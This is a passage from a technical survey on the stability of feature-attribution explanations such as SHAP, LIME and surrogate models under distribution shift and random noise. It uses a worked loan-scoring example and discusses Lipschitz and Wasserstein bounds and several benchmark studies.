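$$\Delta\phi_j = a_j\,(\Delta x_j - \Delta\mu_j)$$

so an update cancels the shift for applicants who moved with the crowd. For someone whose debt stayed at 1 while everybody else's rose, the update does the opposite. It raises that person's debt attribution from −0.6 to 0.

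The same update does not correct the effect of noise, because noisy reference rows have nearly the same average as clean ones. μ_j therefore stays close to 0, and the importances remain at 0.78 and 0.59.

### What a frozen model's attributions depend on

A row's attributions depend only on the model, the row and the reference data, whether or not the model is linear. Covariate shift alone therefore does not change an applicant's explanation. Someone with an income of 1 and a debt of 1 keeps attributions of +0.8 for income and −0.6 for debt, no matter how many heavily indebted people apply.

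In practice, the attributions can still change for two reasons. Kernel SHAP and LIME sample at random, so repeated runs differ slightly unless the analyst fixes the random seed. The lender's software may also draw its reference rows from the latest batch of applications, which changes the reference data without anyone deciding to do so.

Pure concept shift changes none of the three inputs either, and it also leaves P(X) the same. The distribution of a frozen model's attributions is therefore unchanged, and so is any average, ranking or statistical test computed from it. If the true effect of debt on repayment doubles from −0.6 to −1.2, the model's mean squared error rises by 0.36, but the importances of income and debt stay at 0.64 and 0.48. A random-noise test repeated after the shift would also give the same result as before.

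Label shift falls in between. In the earlier example, the share of defaulters doubles, but the share of applicants with large debts rises only from 11.5% to 13%. Average attributions therefore hardly change, although an applicant with large debts becomes nearly twice as likely to default.

Explanations that use outcomes can reflect concept shift. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature among the rows and measures how much the model's error grows. For a linear model with independent standardised features and squared error, it equals 2a_jb_j, where a_j is the model's weight for the feature and b_j is the true weight. In the loan model, it starts at 1.28 for income and 0.72 for debt. When the true effect of debt doubles, debt's importance rises to 1.44 and overtakes income's, although the model has not changed. However, the lender has to wait to see whether borrowers repay,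 and by then can measure the model's error directly.

### A bound on the average change

For a frozen model under covariate shift, it is possible to limit in advance how far the average explanation can move. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, prove such a limit as part of their Explanation Reliability Index. The index turns a measured change Δ in an explanation into a score between 0 and 1:

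$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

It has separate versions for noise in the inputs, redundant features, successive versions of a model, neighbouring moments in a time series, and shifts between populations. In the last of these, Δ is the distance between the average explanation in the old population P and the average explanation in the new population Q. The bound is

$$\bigl\|E_P[\phi(x)] - E_Q[\phi(x)]\bigr\| \le L \cdot W_1(P,Q)$$

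The Lipschitz constant L is the most that an explanation can change per unit of change in the row. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance the rows of P must move to match Q. The proof pairs each old row with a new one so that the average distance between paired rows equals this minimum. Within each pair, the explanations differ by at most L times the distance between the rows, and averaging over the pairs gives the result.

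In the loan model, L is 0.8, the larger of the two weights. The shift in debt has a Wasserstein distance of 1, so the bound is 0.8, and the actual change is 0.6. The noise on both features moves each row by 0.89 on average but barely moves the population. Pairing the old rows with the noisy ones as closely as possible gives a Wasserstein distance of only 0.28, so the bound is 0.23, and the actual change is 0. The Wasserstein distance therefore separates a shift from noise, which the distance moved by individual rows does not.

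The bound applies only if the model and the reference data stay the same, because it assumes one explanation function for both populations. If the lender updates the reference data after the shift, the linear model's average attributions are zero in both periods, and the index gives a perfect score of 1 however far the population has moved.

A high index may not always be desirable. When debts rise by 1, the model's average prediction falls by 0.6. SHAP attributions must add up to the difference between a prediction and the reference average, so if the reference data stay fixed, the average attributions must also fall by 0.6 in total. The index therefore drops to 1/1.6, or about 0.63, even though the explanation correctly reflects the shift. Mougan and colleagues use the same additive property to show that two different predictions always have different explanations.

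Sengupta and colleagues intend the index for small changes and call reliability necessary but not sufficient. One of their checks supports the claim that it is not sufficient. A constant explanation had a perfect score for stability over time, but the features it selected predicted nothing. An explanation that multiplied each input by the model's slope scored only 0.21 for stability, but its top features accounted for 87% of the variance.

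A similar objection applies to their requirement that two features carrying the same information have matching attributions. Sengupta and colleagues prove that SHAP can violate this requirement, using a model that multiplies two features. If the features are independent in the reference data, with averages of 1 and 3, and both equal 2 in the row being explained, the first receives +2.5 and the second −1.5. The index counts this as a failure, but the difference in sign is informative for a reader who wants a comparison with the past, because the first value is above its reference average and the second is below. Drift can produce this situation when two features that used to differ become copies of each other while the reference data still describe the earlier period.

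### Why tree models break the assumption

A finite Lipschitz constant L requires explanations to change gradually, but a decision tree's predictions can jump at a threshold, and the attributions can jump with them. Suppose a tree subtracts 50 points from the score of anyone with more than $20,000 of debt, and half the reference rows are above that threshold. Debt then has an attribution of +25 just below the threshold and −25 just above it. The attributions for two applicants with debts of $19,990 and $20,010 differ by 50 points, or 2,500 points per $1,000 of debt. This ratio grows without limit as the two debts get closer to the threshold from either side, so no finite L is large enough for every pair.

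Sengupta and colleagues prove that if a model's output jumps at some row, any informative explanation, meaning one that changes at least in proportion to the output, must be unstable at that row. This applies to tree ensembles, whose output jumps at split points. They suggest smoothing the model or measuring stability only away from the jumps.

Jumps make individual explanations fragile under both shift and noise, but the two still affect the average differently. Suppose 100 applicants have a debt of 19.5 and another 100 have a debt of 20.5. If every debt rises by 1, the first group crosses the threshold and the average attribution falls from 0 to −25. If each debt rises or falls by 1 at random, about 50 applicants cross upwards and 50 cross downwards, so the average stays near 0. In both cases, the attributions of about 100 applicants change by 50 points.

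A tree's output is constant between splits. Applicants whose debts rise from 5 to 6 keep exactly the same attribution, and so do those whose debts rise from 40 to 60 if the highest split is at 20. A tree's attributions can therefore stay the same after a large shift in one range and change a lot after a small shift in another. The outcome depends on how many applicants are close to a split, and a test on a few typical rows may not reveal it.

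A different bound works for trees. Their outputs have a fixed range, so their attributions do too, and the average attribution of a feature can change by at most that range multiplied by the total variation distance, which is the share of one population that would have to be replaced to obtain the other. In the example with 200 applicants, the shift replaces half the population and the range is 50 points, so the bound is 25 points, which equals the actual change. The random movements also replace half the population, so they have the same bound, even though they don't change the average. Total variation distance ignores how far people moved, so it doesn't distinguish shift from noise as the Wasserstein distance did.

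### What the benchmark tested

Sengupta and colleagues say their benchmark, ERI-Bench, covers images, time series and tabular data. Its four datasets are recordings of brain activity, smartphone motion data labelled by activity, such as walking or sitting, hourly electricity demand in five Norwegian zones, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The motion data and the electricity data, which has columns such as temperature and past demand, are the closest to an ordinary table. The benchmark has no table of borrowers or patients. All its models are neural networks, so it leaves out the tree ensembles common in tabular work.

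The experiments add Gaussian noise, create artificial redundancy among features, compare adjacent time steps, and compare checkpoints saved during training. The paper defines a score for population shift and proves the bound for it, but reports no results for that score. The comparison of time steps is no substitute because it measures how similar the explanations for three o'clock and four o'clock are, while drift would show up between this winter and an earlier one.

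The reported numbers also contain inconsistencies. Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks that averages the model's slopes on the way from a baseline to the row. For this method under noise on the brain data, the main results table lists 0.9968 as Δ, for which larger is worse, while an appendix lists about 0.997 as the stability score, for which larger is better. A Δ of 0.9968 would mean a stability score of 0.50. The same table also contains a negative Δ, which is impossible for a distance. The top method, MCIR, comes from the group's earlier work and has a Δ of zero by construction. The definitions and the bound are therefore more useful for studying drift than the ranking of methods.

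### When features are correlated

So far income and debt have been independent, which makes the marginal and conditional ways of filling in missing features equivalent. Lin and colleagues show how the guarantees diverge when they are not. For Shapley values with d features, the attributions of two rows x and x′ satisfy

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\; C\, \|x-x'\|, \qquad C = \begin{cases} L_f & \text{marginal} \\ L_f + 2BM & \text{conditional} \end{cases}$$

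Here L_f is the most that the model's output can change per unit of change in the row, and B is the largest absolute output. M measures how fast the plausible values of the missing features change when the known ones do. The extra term arises because, under the conditional approach, a change in an applicant's debt changes both an input of the model and which incomes count as plausible for that applicant.

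With independent features M is 0 and the two guarantees coincide. For normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues derive M from the covariance matrix. With two standardised features and a positive correlation ρ, their formula reduces to

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Suppose the lender converts the loan score into a probability with the logistic function, so L_f is 0.25 and B is 1. The constant C then grows as follows.

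| Correlation between income and debt | C, marginal | C, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 2.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 4.66 |

These are limits on the worst case, and Lin and colleagues describe them as conservative. They hold for a move in any direction, so they cannot tell a shift from noise, and they assume a model without jumps, which again rules out trees. A larger limit also doesn't mean that conditional attributions always change more. For the linear loan score, working through the Shapley formula gives the exact conditional attributions:

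$$\phi_{\text{income}} = 0.8\,I - \rho\,(0.3\,I + 0.4\,D), \qquad \phi_{\text{debt}} = -0.6\,D + \rho\,(0.3\,I + 0.4\,D)$$

where I is income and D is debt. The terms in ρ are the credit that the conditional approach moves between the two features.

If every debt rises by 1 while the correlation is 0.8 and the reference data stay the same, marginal attributions change by 0 for income and −0.6 for debt. Conditional attributions change by −0.32 for income and −0.28 for debt. The conditional method therefore assigns more than half of the effect of the debt shift to income, although nobody's income has changed. The conditional attribution vector moves by 0.43, less than the marginal vector's 0.6.

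A model that ignores debt gives the opposite result. With score = income, the same shift changes no scores and, as expected, leaves the marginal attributions unchanged, but the conditional attributions move by −0.4 for income and +0.4 for debt. In either example, conditional attributions could mislead anyone using them to find out which feature has drifted or whether the drift affects the model.

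Conditional attributions also change when the correlation between income and debt changes in the reference data. When the correlation is 0.8, an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1 has conditional attributions of +0.24 for income and −0.04 for debt. If income and debt become unrelated and the lender updates the reference data, the same applicant gets +0.80 and −0.60, even though the averages and the model stay the same. The marginal attributions are +0.80 and −0.60 in both cases.

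Random noise has part of this effect. Adding noise with a variance of 0.5 to each feature lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.53. After an update with these noisy rows, the applicant's attributions are +0.43 and −0.23. Although the noise has no direction, it weakens the correlation and so changes this applicant's explanation in the same way as a real decline in the link between income and debt would.

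Mougan and colleagues give an example in which only the correlation between two features changes, and a linear model's attributions change with it. This happens because they use conditional attributions; a linear model's marginal attributions ignore correlations. Marginal attributions do react if the model contains an interaction. If a model multiplies two features with means of zero and variances of one, and the features are independent in the reference data, each feature's attribution is half the product. Each feature's average attribution is then half the correlation in the new data, so it rises from 0 to 0.1 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.2.

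Lin and colleagues recommend making the model smoother so that its attributions are less sensitive to changes in the rows. They trained neural networks on a table of wine quality ratings with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the penalty increased, the Shapley attributions changed less when they perturbed the inputs, whichever way they filled in the missing features.

This kind of smoothing makes attributions change less under both noise and shift, but it does not restore a ranking that a shift has reversed. If weight decay halved both weights in the loan model, the rise in debt would still move debt ahead of income. Debt would have an importance of 0.35 and income 0.32, instead of 0.70 and 0.64.

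## What random-noise tests measure

The wine experiment by Lin and colleagues was one version of the random-noise test. Other versions differ in detail but follow the same steps:

1. Choose a row, usually one that the model did not see in training.
2. Make copies of it with small random changes.
3. Explain the row and each copy with the same method, model and reference data.
4. Measure how far each copy's explanation is from the original, and report the largest or the average difference.

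A study might repeat this for a hundred rows. The steps don't specify how to scale the differences or make the copies, and both choices affect the result.

### Three ways to score the change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Their score, the local Lipschitz estimate, divides the change in the attributions φ by the change in the row and takes the worst case within a distance ε:

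$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

The first loan model is score = 300 + 4 × income − 5 × debt, with reference averages of 40 for income and 10 for debt. Raising an applicant's income by 0.1 changes the income attribution by 0.4, a ratio of 4. Raising debt by 0.1 gives a ratio of 5, and no combination of the two changes gives a higher ratio. The estimate is therefore 5, and it is the same for every applicant because the model is linear.

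Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested random forests, using a search program to look for the worst copy, with 40 evaluations per row for LIME and SHAP. A forest's output jumps at its splits, so the ratio has no upper limit near them. The estimate therefore depends partly on how close the search came to a split.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, avoided this problem by leaving out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius r:

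$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions have a fixed range. In the earlier tree, the attribution of debt drops from +25 to −25 at a debt of 20. With a radius of 0.1, max-sensitivity is 50 for an applicant with a debt of 19.95 and 0 for one with a debt of 19.5.

Estimates of this score from random copies tend to be too low. If copies of an applicant with a debt of 19.905 are spread evenly over ±0.1, only 2.5% of them cross the split. A test with 20 copies would miss the jump 60% of the time.

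Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, used percentage changes so that methods with different units could be compared:

$$\text{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The small constant ε_min prevents division by zero when the row barely changes. The measure is called relative input stability, and a higher value means a less stable explanation. Two variants replace the change in the row with the change in the model's output or in a neural network's internal values. Agarwal and colleagues wanted these variants because an explanation should change where the model's behaviour changes, even if the row hardly does.

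Using percentage changes can also make SHAP explanations look least stable for people close to the reference average. When an applicant's income rises from $50,000 to $51,000, or 2%, its attribution rises from 40 to 44, or 10%, so the ratio of the two percentage changes is 5. When another applicant's income rises from $41,000 to $42,000, the attribution doubles from 4 to 8 and the ratio is 41, although the $1,000 raise changes this model's output by the same amount for both.

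Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on 100 rows from each of three tables about credit, bail and income, using 50 noisy copies of each row. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages a model's slopes over noisy copies of the row, was the most stable, but it had an advantage because its noise setting, 0.05, was the same as the test's.

These scores are still in use. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) calculated average and maximum sensitivity for LIME, Kernel SHAP and a simpler method on 32 datasets, using 20 copies per row. They concluded that explanation quality depended mainly on the dataset's complexity and feature distributions, and was not always related to how well the models predicted. They also warned that many evaluation measures were designed for images.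 Yeh and colleagues, for example, ran all their experiments on images, where slightly brightening a pixel gives another valid pixel.

### Categories, linked columns and units

Adding a small amount of noise to a table entry can produce an impossible value. The features in COMPAS are categories, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared each row only with real rows nearby. This guarantees valid values, but a row without close neighbours gets no score.

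A more common approach gives each category its own column of 0s and 1s, as Pereira and colleagues do. A tenant is then (1, 0) and an owner (0, 1). Unless the software treats these columns separately, noise turns the tenant into something like (1.03, 0.02). This meaningless difference will affect a neural network, but a decision tree typically splits such a column at 0.5, so the noise has no effect. Housing then appears perfectly stable in the test, even if switching from tenant to owner would greatly change the explanation.

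Agarwal and colleagues instead describe replacing each binary value with a random draw that has a 3% chance of being 1. Taken literally, this sets the column to 0 in 97% of copies, so nearly every copy of a person coded 1 would change category. They say they wanted to alter only a small fraction of values, which suggests they meant to flip each value with a probability of 3%. The two procedures would give very different scores.

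Independent noise also weakens the correlations between columns, though noise of 0.05 standard deviations lowers a correlation of 0.8 only to 0.798. It is a bigger problem when columns are related by an exact rule. If a table contains both monthly and annual income, a noisy copy might combine an annual income of 61 with a monthly income that implies an annual income of 59. No real applicant has that combination, so the model was not trained on such cases and its predictions for them may not be sensible.

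The third difficulty is that the effect of a given amount of noise depends on a feature's units. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 means $50 when income is in thousands of dollars and five cents when it is in dollars. Researchers therefore usually express noise in standard deviations of each feature, but the amount of noise then depends on how much the feature varies between people, which has little to do with how wrong a recorded value might be. If ages have a standard deviation of 14 years, noise of 0.05 changes an applicant's age by about eight months, even though the lender knows the applicant's date of birth.

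Studies also choose very different amounts of noise. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) drew its noise from a standard normal distribution, which has a standard deviation of 1, and made only three copies per row. Scores from studies with different settings are not comparable.

### Copies that stay near real data

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, tried to make more plausible copies of rows. They relied on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real rows occupy only a small part of the space of possible rows. They compared copies that stay in that part with random copies.

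For the random copies, they added Gaussian noise to numbers and switched categories at random. For the plausible ones, they first grouped held-out rows into clusters of about ten, each represented by its most central row, the medoid. To perturb a row, they picked one of the medoids closest to that of its own cluster and moved the row's numbers a small part of the way towards it:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,x^{M}$$

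Each categorical feature took the medoid's value with a small probability. Suppose an applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 20, the medoid has an income of 60 and a debt of 26, and α is 0.05. The copy then has an income of 50.5 and a debt of 20.3. Income and debt rise together, as they do from the applicant to the medoid, both of whom are real people.

Vascotto and colleagues scored each row by the average Spearman correlation between the original's ranking of features and each copy's ranking. Plausible copies gave higher scores, but this does not show that they make a better test, because the researchers had already listed higher scores for such copies among the properties a good measure should have. They also tuned both kinds of copy so that at least 95% kept the same predicted class, but the two kinds could still differ in their distance from the original.

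Their other check is more informative. They trained three neural networks on each dataset and tested whether the networks tended to agree on the rows with stable explanations. The table gives the probability that a row where the networks agree has a higher stability score than a row where they disagree, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The explanations combine three methods designed for neural networks.

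| Dataset | Random copies | Plausible copies |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Cancer | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Bank marketing | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| HELOC (credit lines) | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Beans | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| White wine | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Ocean | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Plausible copies did better on five datasets, but often only slightly, and the cancer result comes from only 50 test rows. Random copies did much better on Adult. Vascotto and colleagues had already removed highly correlated features, which took away much of the problem that plausible copies are meant to solve.

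They left out LIME and SHAP as too unstable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) did the same after comparing them, on a neural network, with a method built for such networks. On the bank and HELOC data, LIME and SHAP both had average robustness scores below 0.5, much lower than the other method's scores.

Plausible copies would not fully solve the problem for LIME and SHAP, because both methods evaluate the model on rows that need not resemble real data, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out. Suppose one model uses 4 × annual income and another uses 8 × annual income − 48 × monthly income. Each real applicant gets the same score from both models. When annual income rises by 1 and monthly income rises to match, the first model's marginal SHAP attributions move by 4 and the second's by about 8.9. The second model gets a worse stability score even though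 the copy is perfectly realistic, because SHAP combines one person's annual income with another's monthly income.

### Noise, missing values and shuffled columns

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used two perturbations besides Gaussian noise. They deleted entries and filled the gaps with medians, and they shuffled some columns among the rows. Shuffling keeps each column's distribution but breaks its links with the other columns. They applied all three perturbations to four tables, on wine, beans, rice and bacterial proteins, with five types of model.

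They aimed to use the model's uncertainty to predict which explanations would be unstable. For a random forest, uncertainty is how much the trees disagree. Uncertainty and instability usually rose together as each perturbation grew stronger. This is weak evidence by itself, because any two quantities that worsen steadily with noise will be almost perfectly correlated over seven noise levels.

Their comparison of individual rows is stronger. They used random forests, the tree version of SHAP and ten levels of noise up to 0.2 standard deviations. They measured stability with Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. For the 11 wine features, a value of 0.74 means about 7 of the 55 pairs swap. Mikriukov and colleagues counted an explanation as stable if τ was at least 0.7. The shares for all rows below follow from the precision and recall they report.

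| Dataset | Average τ, all rows | Average τ, less uncertain half | Stable, all rows | Stable, less uncertain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.74 | 0.78 | 64% | 74% |
| Beans | 0.82 | 0.94 | 81% | 99.6% |
| Rice | 0.88 | 0.97 | 88% | 100% |

Uncertainty was a good indicator of fragile explanations for beans and rice but only a modest one for wine. With LIME and a neural network on the wine data, keeping only the less uncertain half lowered the average τ slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73.

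Shuffling columns gave the weakest link between uncertainty and instability. This matters for drift because, of the three perturbations, shuffling is the closest to a change in how features are related. The design may explain part of the weakness, since the largest setting shuffled 25% of the columns, which is fewer than two in the rice and protein tables. The row-by-row comparison used only Gaussian noise, so it doesn't show whether the link is really weaker under shuffling. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes earlier work by Pawlicki, which found that shuffling values disturbed SHAP more than Gaussian noise did.

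*Quantifying Trust*, an August 2026 preprint open for comment on PREreview, tested SHAP on data from 1,100 patients with various cancers, adding Gaussian noise and leaving out features in a structured way. Across noise levels, the Jaccard index was 0.778 and the Spearman correlation of the rankings was 0.858. The Jaccard index divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either, so two lists of eight features that share seven would score 0.778.

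That is high agreement for genetic data, where two random short lists would have almost nothing in common. However, an average over noise levels does not show how quickly agreement falls as noise grows. The study also proposes a combined index of 0.770 as a benchmark for cancer research, but this value depends on the chosen noise and the number of features, so another hospital could not use it as a pass mark.

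The repeated appearance of one gene, SPRR1B, in this test cannot confirm that the model captures robust biological signals, although the preprint treats it as confirmation. A measurement that merely revealed which laboratory had processed the sample could appear just as consistently if a model relied on it. Leaving out features resembles a real failure, such as a laboratory dropping a test, but it doesn't reproduce a change in the patients or their diseases.

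### What a tester can conclude

The best argument for these tests is that they keep the model, the population and the reference data the same, so a difference between two explanations must come from the change in the row or from randomness in the explainer. The tester can measure that randomness separately by explaining an unchanged row several times. Conti and colleagues explained each row 50 times on four datasets. On two of them, SHAP returned practically identical values every time, while LIME varied more.

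The rest depends partly on how smooth the model is. The bound by Lin and colleagues implies this, and *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) also proves it for SHAP. Explainers can therefore be compared fairly only on the same model, and models only with the same explainer.

The tests are also easy to repeat and need neither outcomes nor later data. With LIME at the settings Agarwal and colleagues used, testing 100 rows with 50 copies each takes about 5 million model evaluations, which is manageable for a small model. Testing every explanation as a deployed system produces it is less practical, so Mikriukov and colleagues proposed uncertainty as a substitute that takes less computation.

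When the noise matches known measurement error, as it can for blood pressure readings, the test shows how much an explanation could change if the measurement were repeated. Unstable explanations can also help identify rows on which models disagree. In the HELOC data, the three networks of Vascotto and colleagues disagreed on 44% of rows with unstable explanations and 18% of rows with stable ones, but in the beans data there was almost no difference.

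A stable explanation may still be a poor one, as the constant explanation showed. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing can make explanations both more stable and more faithful. On images of handwritten digits, averaging slopes over noisy copies did both, cutting max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, LIME was the least robust of three methods, but its explanations came closest to the known workings of simple models. A lender who chose an explainer by its noise score alone could therefore pick a less accurate one.

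A good score also doesn't show that explanations will stay the same after the model is retrained, because the test never changes the model. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) test this in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* by training models on different random samples of the same data. They also call this a random perturbation, but it measures sensitivity to the choice of training sample rather than to noise added to rows.

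Even for a frozen model, the score applies only to the kinds of rows in the test. If all past applicants had debts between 5 and 15 and the earlier tree splits only at 20, small noise never moves anyone across the split, so every applicant gets a perfect score. A rise of 8 in debts, however, would move some applicants across it. Noise strong enough to reach the split would also give some applicants negative debts.

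The same-class rule can also hide changes in decisions caused by drift. Agarwal and colleagues, like Vascotto and colleagues, discard any copy whose predicted class differs from the original's. This is reasonable for testing whether an explanation is steady while the decision stays the same. But a rise in debts can turn approvals into refusals, and a US lender must send reasons to the applicants it refuses.

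## Experiments that impose a structured shift

Researchers can also impose a structured shift on the data, for example by changing one correlation or raising every income, and observe how it affects explanations of a frozen model. Unlike with real drift, they know exactly what changed. The results depend heavily on the type and size of shift they choose.

### Training explanations against many shifts

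*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) studies surrogates, which are simple models trained to copy the predictions of a complex one. A surrogate can be a logistic regression or a short set of rules, and people read it as an explanation of the complex model. Its fidelity here is the share of rows for which both models predict the same class.

They begin with a case in which perfect fidelity hides a wrong explanation. In lending terms, suppose a model approves everyone with above-average savings, and income and savings have always been perfectly correlated. A surrogate that approves everyone with an above-average income then agrees with the model on every applicant, although the model ignores income. If the correlation weakens to ρ and both features are normally distributed, their agreement becomes

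$$\text{fidelity} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

Fidelity is 80% when the correlation is 0.8 and 50%, no better than chance, when the correlation is 0. Raising everyone's income and savings by one standard deviation would leave fidelity at 100%, so that shift would not expose the error. Random noise would expose it by weakening the correlation. Fidelity falls only to 98% with noise of 0.05 standard deviations, a common setting in stability tests, but to 67% with noise of one standard deviation.

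Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted surrogates that remain accurate under shifts that nobody has specified in advance. Their method, ROPE, looks for the surrogate E whose worst disagreement with the model B is smallest:

$$\min_{E}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(E(x+\delta),\,B(x+\delta)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The loss ℓ measures disagreement, and δ is a shift added to every row. The set Δ limits the change in each feature and the total change across features, so a shift can be large in a few features or small in many.

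This minimum is hard to compute, so ROPE lets each row have its own worst shift, which gives an upper limit on the original quantity. For a linear surrogate, training repeats three steps:

1. Take a row from the data.
2. Find the allowed change to that row that increases the disagreement most.
3. Adjust the surrogate so that it copies the model better on the changed row.

In the savings example, step 2 would change savings without changing income. A surrogate based on income would then fail, and training would push it towards using savings. Because rows can move in different directions, the procedure also protects against changes in spread and correlation, as long as no row has to move further than Δ allows.

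Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on three datasets that each contain two natural groups: defendants in two US states, students in two school districts, and patients in two California counties. They built each explanation on one group and measured its fidelity on the other. The results below are for a five-layer neural network. MUSE is an earlier method that produces rules.

| Explanation | Bail, first → second group | School | Health |
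|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

ROPE with several rule sets had the highest fidelity in both groups on all three datasets. ROPE with a single logistic regression did less well. On the school data it lost no fidelity, but SHAP was still slightly more faithful even after its own fidelity fell. When tree ensembles and support vector machines replaced the neural network, the older methods lost 11% to 25% of their fidelity, compared with 1% to 4% for ROPE.

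Lakkaraju and colleagues turned LIME and SHAP into surrogates by keeping the local models of a few representative rows and applying the nearest one to each new row. The drop for LIME and SHAP therefore measures what happens when old explanations are reused for new people, whereas lenders normally calculate fresh attributions for each applicant.

Another test built the explanation from the second group's data, a step similar to updating the reference data after drift. The model being explained was a logistic regression, so its true weights were known. On the bail data, the distance between the explanation's weights and the true ones was 4.4 for LIME, 4.3 for SHAP and 2.7 for ROPE.

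To test different kinds of shift separately, Lakkaraju and colleagues generated tables with two to ten normally distributed features and changed the correlations, averages or variances. When correlations changed, LIME and SHAP lost nearly as much fidelity as MUSE, while ROPE lost less than 10%. When averages or variances changed, the losses for LIME and SHAP were closer to ROPE's. This fits the savings example, in which only a change in the correlation revealed that the explanation was wrong.

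The artificial data make these results hard to generalise. The outcomes were random, so the network had no real pattern to learn. The paper also describes drawing a single correlation between −1 and 1 for all pairs of features, but many negative values cannot hold for every pair at once. With ten features, for example, the shared correlation cannot be below −1/9.

ROPE also did better when Lakkaraju and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the data and built the explanations again. Its new explanations were 18% to 21% more similar to its original ones than the older methods' were to theirs. But this test compared the structure of explanations, whereas the tests of artificial shifts measured fidelity, so the study cannot show whether the effect of noise predicts the effect of a shift.

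*Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy et al., 2020) used similar tables, with outcomes that depended on a row's distance from the centre. The shifts either changed the correlations by up to 0.2 or raised the variances by 0.25 to 0.75. The paper's method, which trains a second network to estimate the model's error, outperformed LIME and SHAP under both shifts. The score was the change in the prediction after setting the top-ranked quarter of the features to zero. This score favours the paper's method, which also ranks features by removing them.

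High fidelity after a shift is not evidence that the model is still accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network on Californian house prices, using only homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. Fidelity here is R², the share of the variation in those predictions that the surrogate reproduces.

| Homes | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
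|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

At high incomes, the surrogate copied the network as well as before. The network's error grew by almost 80%, however, and the surrogate became more accurate than the network. At low incomes, the surrogate's fidelity to the network fell sharply, although the network was nearly as accurate as before. Eshbaugh attributes this drop to a more curved response at low incomes. A narrower range of predictions could also contribute, because the same copying error then gives a lower R².

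### Noise and a directional shift on the same models

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, compared random noise with a structured shift directly. They trained random forests and XGBoost models on 70% of each dataset, froze them, and changed the remaining rows in one of two ways:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon,\quad \varepsilon\sim N(0,I) \qquad\text{or}\qquad x' = x\,U + s\,d$$

The first perturbation is the usual Gaussian noise. The second multiplies each feature by a random factor U between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifts it by s, up or down according to a random sign d. Zafar and colleagues call this "uniform noise", but they describe it as a directional shift in each feature's average. That requires drawing d once per feature, because the shifts up and down would cancel out if every entry had its own sign.

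They explained the predictions with the tree version of SHAP, ranked the features by mean absolute attribution and compared the rankings before and after the shift. Two of their five datasets give contrasting results. Communities and Crime has 128 features describing US communities, and the artificial dataset has 20. The last two columns show their agreement scores converted to numbers of features.

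| Data and model | Change | ROC-AUC, before → after | Top 3 features kept | Top 10 features kept | Top 10 positions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities, forest | Noise | 90.2 → 89.2 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Communities, forest | Directional | 90.2 → 81.1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Communities, XGBoost | Noise | 89.4 → 89.2 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Communities, XGBoost | Directional | 89.4 → 81.4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
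| Artificial, forest | Noise | 94.7 → 84.6 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
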